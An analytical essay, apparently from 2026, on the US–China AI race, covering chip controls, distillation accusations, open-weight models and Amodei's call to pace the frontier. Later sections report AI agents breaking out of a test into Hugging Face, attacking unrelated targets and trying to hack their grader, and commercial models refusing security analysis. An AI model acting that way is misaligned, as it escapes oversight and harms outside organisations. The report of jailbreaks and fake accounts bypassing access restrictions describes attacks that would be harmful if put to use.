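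Critics reply that the shortage forced Chinese labs to become more efficient. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that after the 2022 controls Chinese researchers shifted toward subjects such as compressing models and running them efficiently. Chinese developers also responded to American policy announcements by copying open-source AI projects to work on. In the weeks around those announcements, new copies per project rose about 12 times as much for Chinese projects as for American ones.

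The timing is consistent with the controls being responsible, but doesn't prove it. The controls came into force a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the boom that followed its release gave researchers everywhere a reason to make models cheaper. Jin and colleagues describe their findings as associations.

DeepSeek's R1 became the favorite example for both sides. Epoch estimates that its training took about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4's, and it scored nearly 14 points higher. These figures alone do not show that DeepSeek overcame the export controls, because efficiency was improving quickly everywhere. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a lab in January 2025 could have matched GPT-4 with about a twenty-seventh of its compute. R1 did much more than match GPT-4, so it may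 have been somewhat ahead of the trend or simply on it. It also ran on H800s, chips that Nvidia had made for China to comply with the first round of controls, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a lab cannot get good chips.

US export controls on chips could have both slowed Chinese labs and pushed them to use computing power more efficiently. Chinese labs have moved closer to the frontier since 2022, so the controls have at most slowed their catching up. Nobody has measured by how much, because that would require knowing what DeepSeek or Moonshot would have built with ten times as many chips.

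### How much a compute lead protects

In December 2026 a paper by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some support to critics of the company's argument. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more chips, had dominated recent gains in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

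Seven months earlier, Anthropic's *2028* paper had said that most gains in AI had historically come from using more compute. Both statements can be true if compute's share of the gains has since fallen, but the newer one weakens the case for relying on chip controls.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is also within reach of a Chinese lab. If DeepSeek's 50,000 chips had all been as good as Nvidia's H100 and had run at 40 percent of their rated speed, they could have completed one in about two months. Some were probably weaker, and Anthropic's largest models may well have needed more than 10²⁶ operations, as a commenter pointed out in reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But a shortage of chips for the final training run can't be the main thing keeping Chinese labs from matching most of the Claude models released in 2026.

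They also need to know what to train, and the experiments that produce better methods use compute too. When the figures came out, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said compute remained an important basis of AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If that is right, a compute lead protects the United States mostly by producing a lead in methods, which lasts only as long as the methods stay secret.

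Epoch's figure of sixfold efficiency gains a year gives a rough idea of how long a lead in chips would protect American labs if both countries learned every new method at the same time. A lab with a ninth of the compute could match today's American models once efficiency had improved ninefold, which would take about 15 months. A lab with 3.5 times less compute would need a little over eight months, close to the eight-month lag that CAISI measured in April 2026. The match may be luck, but it suggests that a lead in chips keeps American labs months ahead, and that good security at those labs could help as much as more chips.

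Anthropic seems to agree about secrecy. When the testing nonprofit METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

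### A shorter lag with the same gap

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence of this. If progress has sped up, a lag of the same number of months now represents a larger gap in capability.

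The lag in months has shortened, but the gap in capability has hardly changed because models now improve faster. As thezvi wrote of K3, there are fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". By Epoch AI's figures, the best models gained about 14 points a year after September 2024, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of about eight points. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average, but Epoch AI puts that gap at eight points too, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

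If the lag had stayed at seven months while progress was 1.9 times as fast, the gap would have grown to about 15 points. This calculation extrapolates from METR's result, which covers one company and a different index. It still shows why an official told that China is "four months behind" needs to know how much American labs achieved in those months.

Chinese labs can also use AI to speed up their research. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which helps any lab short of chips. The capability gap will widen only if American labs gain more from their own models than Chinese labs gain from theirs or from copying American labs.

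### What the measurements can support

The data support the first of the five premises best. Whichever method is right, Chinese labs have been close enough since 2025 that a delay of several months would matter, though a delay of a few days hardly would. The data bear only partly on the fourth premise. They give some reason to think that chip controls and better security would protect the American lead, but much less reason to think that lighter regulation or a Gulf investor would.

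On the third premise, the record so far gives little reason to expect a lead in models to last. Chinese labs matched each American advance up to early 2026 within 14 months, and usually much sooner. That could change if AI research starts to compound. Benchmarks cannot show what China's government would do with better models, or whether staying ahead is worth what a company proposes to give up for it.

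## 2017–2026: What China has been trying to achieve in AI

A lab that trails by a few months may be trying to overtake the leader, or may just be using what the leader has discovered. The Chinese government's published plans give little support to the claim that it is racing to build AGI first, which the strongest form of the China argument depends on.

### What Beijing has planned

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defense circles noticed it at once. Transformer cites a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

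Later plans are more specific about what AI is for. The most urgent aims of the AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of China's strategy, are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The initiative resembles Internet+, a 2015 program for spreading the internet through existing industries, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but only in a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That commitment may be weaker than it seems, because the Chinese term also means "general-purpose" AI, the kind that is useful in many industries.

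The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to centralize compute, which a state project to build AGI by the American method would require. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but it does little to rule out a race between companies, since American labs are trying to build AGI without the US government having centralized compute.

Chinese labs also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu, a leading Beijing lab also known as Z.ai, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair because Alibaba, like Google, can fund research from its own revenue. A lab that can't get enough advanced chips also has less use for money, so low spending reflects China's constraints as well as its aims.

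Beijing still takes AI seriously. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls it "far and away the technology they care the most about". Chinese officials can sound quite competitive when they write for a domestic audience. In April 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey that placed China in the first tier of AI powers and at a critical window. About two weeks later Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state research academy, wrote in *Qiushi* that Xi Jinping had twice led Politburo study sessions on AI and considered its faster development a strategic question for the country.

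In July, shortly before foreign guests arrived for an AI conference in Shanghai, a People's Daily commentary by Huan Yu Ping (2026) urged everyone to give up "the narrow thinking of zero-sum games". The domestic articles are probably a better guide to what officials want. Officials want China to lead in AI, which is a broader goal than reaching AGI first.

### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, denies that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance, though he doesn't deny that the US and China compete. He calls the race story a "dangerous fiction" and concludes, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he says that the companies racing to AGI are American.

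American calls for such a race are easy to find, but China's published plans contain nothing comparable. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

Rendall and colleagues think some of the promoters believe what they say and others may be exaggerating. They compare the technology industry to earlier lobbies that had privileged information about a foreign threat and stood to gain from a tough response. They also point out that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

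A secret Chinese program would not appear in a published plan, but it would need a great many advanced chips, and Chinese executives complain that they don't have enough for their ordinary work. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is strongest on the government. Its bigger weakness is the evidence about Chinese labs, which is more mixed and changed during 2026.

### What the labs want

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made clear that he is devoted to that goal. Liang had a reason to sound ambitious in front of investors, but his remarks weren't meant for Washington.

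Chinese labs have also begun to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help. In June, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that the labs hoped to use it to close the gap with Anthropic. In September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies published a roadmap called "The Last AI Built by Humans" (CNA, 2026, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*). Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, has called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it could weaken human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

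Practice lags somewhat behind this talk. The Chinese technology site Leiphone, in *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, reported in October that everybody was using AI to improve the systems used to build models, but nobody really dared to let it change a model's parameters. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, likewise saw no sign of an imminent breakthrough in China.

Many Chinese scientists also expect a different route to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, argues that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that each country's picture of AGI reflects the strengths it already has, chips in America and manufacturing in China. If she is right, Chinese labs might adopt the American picture once they had more chips.

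Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, thinks Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most experts believe. In his view, they see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to American labs and then build on the results.

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a government doesn't have to seek AGI for its companies to reach it, or for its army and security services to use it afterwards. The US government didn't plan GPT-4, and the Pentagon now buys OpenAI's models. Chinese officials who think of AI as a kind of electricity would still want a system that could break into American networks.

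Beijing can also change policy quickly. It abandoned zero-Covid within weeks in December 2022, after defending it for almost three years. It could order its labs to pool their chips just as suddenly, and a five-year plan would give little warning. But pooling would not add any chips, so a national project would still face an American advantage of about nine to one in total compute.

The reply supports part of the China argument's second premise, that China would use an advantage harmfully, but it does not show that the state is racing. It also makes the case for American speed harder to make, because if Chinese labs are fast followers, they will probably reach AGI sooner when American labs show them how.

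### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi* published an essay on global AI governance under the pen name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The warning is one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the shortage of computing in poor countries. But eleven days later the journal's website republished the part containing the warning, so the editors evidently stood by it.

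Chinese officials had been moving in this direction. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), an official safety framework warned that AI might show a self-accelerating trend. In July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website discussed whether AI could escape control. Unlike Qing Yuan, who quoted no skeptics, the commentator quoted a prominent one, Yann LeCun, as well as people who were worried. The commentator blamed the incident on America's neglect of safety.

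According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers the November passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The phrase for "intelligence explosion" is also somewhat ambiguous, since some Chinese readers understand it more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

Qing Yuan's essay recommends better tools for detecting risks, safety limits that nobody may cross, and cooperation that starts with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. It does not ask anyone to slow down. It also blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. The claim that no country can handle the danger alone suits China, because it is also an argument against American chip controls. That doesn't make the concern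 insincere, just as Anthropic's commercial interests don't make its fears insincere, but it is worth waiting to see what each will give up. Two months before the essay, Beijing had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", as Thorbecke noted.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. If American officials announce a race for dominance, Chinese officials have reason to fear losing it, and Chinese experts who want safety rules start to look as if they are helping the United States. Beijing then gives its labs more support and fewer restrictions, and Americans conclude that they were right about the race.

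Some evidence supports the middle of this chain. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is one remark from an unnamed person, but it describes the effect the theory predicts.

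American talk of an AI race has not kept arguments for caution out of the Chinese press. In early 2026 an interviewer for People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, told the AI researcher Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that some developed countries were pursuing superintelligence at full speed. Zeng replied that AI must not become an arms race and that it would be better to slow down a little and get safety right. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an English version.

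In a blog post that went viral in September, DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu wrote that he felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" and that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). But the arms race he described was between companies, whose models would replace him whether or not he worked on one, and he would have had the same worry about being replaced if every company were Chinese.

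American policy may have had more effect than American talk. A speaker based in China argues in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* that the chip controls forced China's semiconductor firms to coordinate and therefore advance faster. That is plausible, though China would have had good reasons to want its own chips even without the controls.

The timing doesn't fit a simple version of the theory that American race talk drove China's decisions. American fears of a race date from 2017 and were partly a response to China's plan, so the first provocation, if it was one, came from Beijing. American race talk increased sharply in 2024 and 2025, yet in the Five-Year Plan that followed, China committed only to exploring general AI. Chinese interest in self-improvement grew in 2026 as Anthropic reported progress with it, but a lab would copy a promising method whether or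 not American politicians called the competition a race. Proof would have to come from inside the Chinese government, such as documents citing American statements as a reason to change course. Without it, race talk is a plausible cause of Chinese decisions, but nobody can say how much it mattered.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues worry that Washington could goad Beijing into a race, and that this would be dangerous in three ways. One is that America might lose. On its own, this is a weak reason to go slower, since slowing down doesn't improve a country's chances of winning. It is a stronger reason if China would otherwise have stayed out of the race.

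Another danger is war. A race would speed up the automation of warfare, possibly including decisions about nuclear weapons, and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might also attack before it was too late. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

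Rendall and colleagues admit that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that both countries' nuclear weapons make an attack very risky. But by Sheehan's account, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient, an idea that nuclear security specialists find hard to accept. Leaders could still start a war if they wrongly believed it.

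The last danger is that people lose control of AI. A race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever takes the fewest precautions. A single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. Unlike the danger of losing to China, this one would exist even if China never joined the race, because American labs can race each other.

Leopold Aschenbrenner answers that a lead gives America time to make its systems safe, and Amodei agrees. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to do nothing while America builds superintelligence. It also requires the American government to use the lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

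They would rather have both countries share safety research, because neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing is harder with AI because some of the methods that make a model follow instructions also make it more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

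## Summer 2026: American labs against Chinese open-weight models

By the summer of 2026, Chinese labs were giving away models that did much of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 ranked alongside GPT-5.5 on one leaderboard, at about a fifth of the cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. Because companies could switch to these models and stop paying American labs, the models threatened the labs' sales as well as the American lead, and a policy against them could protect both.

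### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic had made its case in May, two months before K3, in its *2028* paper, which describes two possible futures. In one, Washington has tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match a 2028 advance as large as Mythos Preview until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has done neither, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China then wins much of the world market with cheaper models that are second-tier but good enough, running in Huawei and Alibaba data centers.

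Besides tighter chip controls, Anthropic asks the government to promote American AI abroad, help labs share information about distillation attacks, and clarify in law that such attacks are illegal. It does not ask for a ban on open-weight models, though it warns that anyone can remove their safeguards.

The bad future looks a lot like the present, since the paper put Chinese labs only "several months" behind. Anthropic's case therefore depends on how much its remedies would lengthen the American lead. In July its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). On those numbers, distillation has shortened the lead by six to nine months.

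### The accusations

The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI began raising concerns about distillation privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo, the accounts had used third-party routers that hid where the requests came from.

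Anthropic published numbers 11 days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators in June.

| Firm | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |
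| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning by agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts. The first three campaigns used about 24,000 accounts. The Standard reported that Alibaba's campaign used almost 25,000 between April 22 and June 5. That works out to about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make. Anthropic says it recognizes a campaign by the pattern across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill.

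Anthropic identified the labs from internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic holds the logs. Just Security treats OpenAI's disclosure as corroboration, and to some extent it is, but both companies compete with the firms they accuse. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory that repeated the charges and said the activity was "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies also accused StepFun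 and Zhipu. The agencies have their own sources, though they may have relied partly on the companies' logs.

The models' prose provides some independent evidence. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to name the lab behind a piece of AI writing. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the lab for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the models tested usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. The researchers suggest distillation as a possible reason. This fits the charge against Moonshot better than Anthropic's charge against Alibaba, although the federal advisory says Alibaba distilled GPT-5 too. A model can also pick up Claude's style from text that Claude's users have posted online, and a similar style doesn't show that a lab copied coding skills.

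Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the letter. In response to the September advisory, China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

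The ministry has a point about the technique, though that doesn't excuse fake accounts. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that Thinking Machines, an American lab, trained its Inkling model partly on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their models' output. In 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to let it train on copyrighted works without paying for them. This makes its complaint that DeepSeek free-rides on other people's work weaker than its complaints about broken contracts and disguised customers.

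### How much distillation helped

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimated how much the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported in February helped the Chinese labs. Its author had worked on Olmo 3, an open model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. If each of Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two labs together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar training set for Olmo 3. On the same assumption, Alibaba would have collected about 290 to 720 billion.

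That is enough to improve a model noticeably, but training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons researchers have to work out case by case. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from its own successes. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, which use most of the compute. Interconnects said Anthropic was right to be concerned but that distillation was not a crucial factor. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that losing access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese labs much.

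The federal agencies disagree, and CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation is "the core" of the Chinese firms' development strategy. Interconnects made its estimate before the Alibaba accusation, and Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects, so the true effect may be larger than the estimate suggests. Still, proof of distillation doesn't establish that it halved the American lead. Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that facilitated distillation. If he is right about the value of distillation and the closures work, Chinese labs should fall visibly further behind.

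The law gives Anthropic little help for now. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, says in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that querying a model over the internet "is not exporting the model", so export controls don't cover it.

### The dispute after Kimi K3

In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Dario Amodei argued that a developer who publishes a model's parameters can no longer cut off a user, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI asked for a "coherent national framework" under which the government would evaluate new models quickly and give network defenders the most powerful ones. OpenAI insisted that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", but had not explained how open-weight models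 would fit into the framework.

Officials were already receptive. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had not yet written detailed standards for American models. The labs had reason to complain about unequal treatment. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company temporarily shut off access for everyone in response. No American agency could bring about a similar shutdown of a model that people had already downloaded.

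David Sacks and other critics warned of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies would use safety rules to keep smaller competitors out. Anthropic's record fits this only in part. Weeks earlier, it had endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would bind Anthropic too, requiring independent testing every six months and letting the state sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. But a large lab can afford such tests more easily than a startup, so it could still gain from rules that burden it.

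Advocates of open models feared that treating distillation as theft would also restrict models whose developers hadn't copied anyone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to President Trump, was harsher, telling Republicans in the Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (2026) not to let the labs turn patriotic language "into a protection racket". Much of his article is a partisan complaint about Anthropic's support for nonprofits, but he accepted that the challenge from China was real.

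OpenAI had used competition with China differently a year earlier. In March 2025 it told the White House that American AI "built on democratic principles" should prevail over the Communist Party's. Later that year it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory and that OpenAI tested the effects of deliberately retraining the models for harmful purposes. If the lead is measured by worldwide adoption, a free American model helps, because developers who want to run their own AI don't have to choose a Chinese one.

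Meta had promoted its Llama models to businesses as a way to control their own data and cut costs, saying the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4o. It had also cited DeepSeek when opposing export controls on open-weight models. Companies have therefore cited Chinese competition as a reason both to publish models and to worry about their publication.

### Security, origin and money

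Amodei's security argument applies to open-weight models from any country, since nobody can recall American ones such as gpt-oss or Llama either. Chinese models do seem to have weaker safeguards. In tests by the US government's CAISI that Anthropic cites, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for the American models. But this difference matters less against a skilled attacker, who can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model.

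Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, another American company, in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines.

A model's national origin raises different worries. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. This matters far more for teaching history than for working on spreadsheets. A Chinese developer could also hide harmful behavior in a model, but Anthropic doesn't allege in its paper or its February report that anyone has. Depending on a downloaded model is less risky than depending on a hosted service, since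 Beijing can't take back the copy. Companies that rely on getting future versions are more exposed, especially if Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models private, as Anthropic believes.

Anthropic has a clear commercial interest, because it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion, and cheap competitors make its future profits less certain. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, described the skills that Alibaba's campaign targeted as Claude's most commercially valuable. But the accusation could also hurt Anthropic, which makes it somewhat more credible than an ordinary complaint about a competitor. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Osmonbekov that the accusation might make the company look strategically important, but that investors would probably give more weight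 to doubts about its profitability.

### Whom withholding a model delays

Commey's paper offers a way to judge the security argument separately from the money. It assumes that a lab already has a model that could be used for attack or defense, and asks how long each group would need to get an adequate substitute if the lab kept the model private. Substitutes might come from theft, distillation, the group's own research or another country's release. If a group obtains them at an average rate of λ per year, its chance of having one after t years is

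P(substitute by time t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Publishing the model raises that chance to one, so the access that publication adds is e^(−λt). In Commey's example, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 and ordinary defenders 0.70. After a year, 61 percent of the sophisticated attackers would have a substitute anyway, compared with 50 percent of the defenders, so publication would add more access for the defenders than for those attackers. But it would add the most for casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. That can be reason enough to withhold it.

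A lab can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This gives them a head start only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before publication. If defenders do so at a rate of μ per year and the lab waits τ years, the chance of success is

P(head start) = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's baseline values, defenders need about five months on average, and a six-month wait succeeds about 60 percent of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, a one-year wait succeeds only 11 percent of the time.

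Commey chose these numbers for illustration, so they can't settle whether a particular lab should publish. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 44 percent, helping defenders first was best in 31 percent, and keeping the model private was best in 18 percent. With a wider range of assumptions, keeping the model private was best in 32 percent.

Another country's release raises λ for everyone who can use the model. Once a Chinese lab publishes an equally capable model, an American lab that withholds its own no longer delays those users, but it may still deprive defenders of a useful tool. K3 had this effect only in part. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips, which a government could obtain but most lone hackers could not, unless they rented access. K3 was also worse at hacking than the best American models, so keeping those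 models private still delayed attackers, perhaps by the four to seven months that the British testing institute estimated. The delay could be shorter if attackers stole a model, or longer if they needed time to put a published one to use.

The same reasoning weakens the security case for banning Chinese open-weight models in the United States. A ban might stop American companies from renting them to casual attackers, but foreign governments and criminals would keep the copies they already have. It would mostly delay law-abiding users, including researchers like Venkatasubramanian and security teams like Hugging Face's, and would do more for American labs' sales than for security. If Washington wants to delay attackers, it has to act before the next model comes out, by limiting the chips and distillation that help Chinese labs build it.

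## Autumn 2026: Labs call for slowing down within the American lead

For years AI companies had warned that slowing down would help China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei still gave that warning, but he concluded that American labs should slow down, by no more than their lead over Chinese labs. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed the same day that the industry should slow down.

### What led to the essay

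In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and he feared that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of the same kind could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at other labs, including his own.

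The break-in was one of many. Parrack lists other targets, including a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia and a German software wiki that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of such activity.

Four days before the essay, researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," Coxon wrote of the two companies. The post had 172 million views by the time of *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Amodei did not give the resignation as a reason, but it probably brought his essay a much larger audience.

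He had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and that slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
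2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments would have to help, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei calls this pacing. It does not mean that labs stop training models.

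### The lead as a limit

Under the second step, as Bauschard reports it, democracies can slow down only by the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, those projects could pull ahead and be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

If Chinese labs reach any given capability seven months after American ones, the average gap in 2025 by Epoch AI's measure, the rule allows American labs to delay by up to seven months. With the full delay, both sides would reach the capability at the same time. But the estimate could easily be wrong by three months in either direction.

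| True lead | After a seven-month delay | After a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China 3 months ahead | Level |
| 7 months | Level | America 3 months ahead |
| 10 months | America 3 months ahead | America 6 months ahead |

A government that wanted to be sure it would not fall behind would therefore allow a slowdown of only four months. If the lead turned out to be ten months, the government would have given up six months of safety work unnecessarily.

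Such mistakes are easier to correct during a gradual slowdown than during a single delay. At half speed, American labs would use up a seven-month lead in 14 months, and at three-quarters speed in 28. If the lead were really only four months, half speed would exhaust it in eight, but the labs might notice from new Chinese models that the gap was closing too fast, and speed up. This works only if Chinese labs release their best models or American intelligence knows about them.

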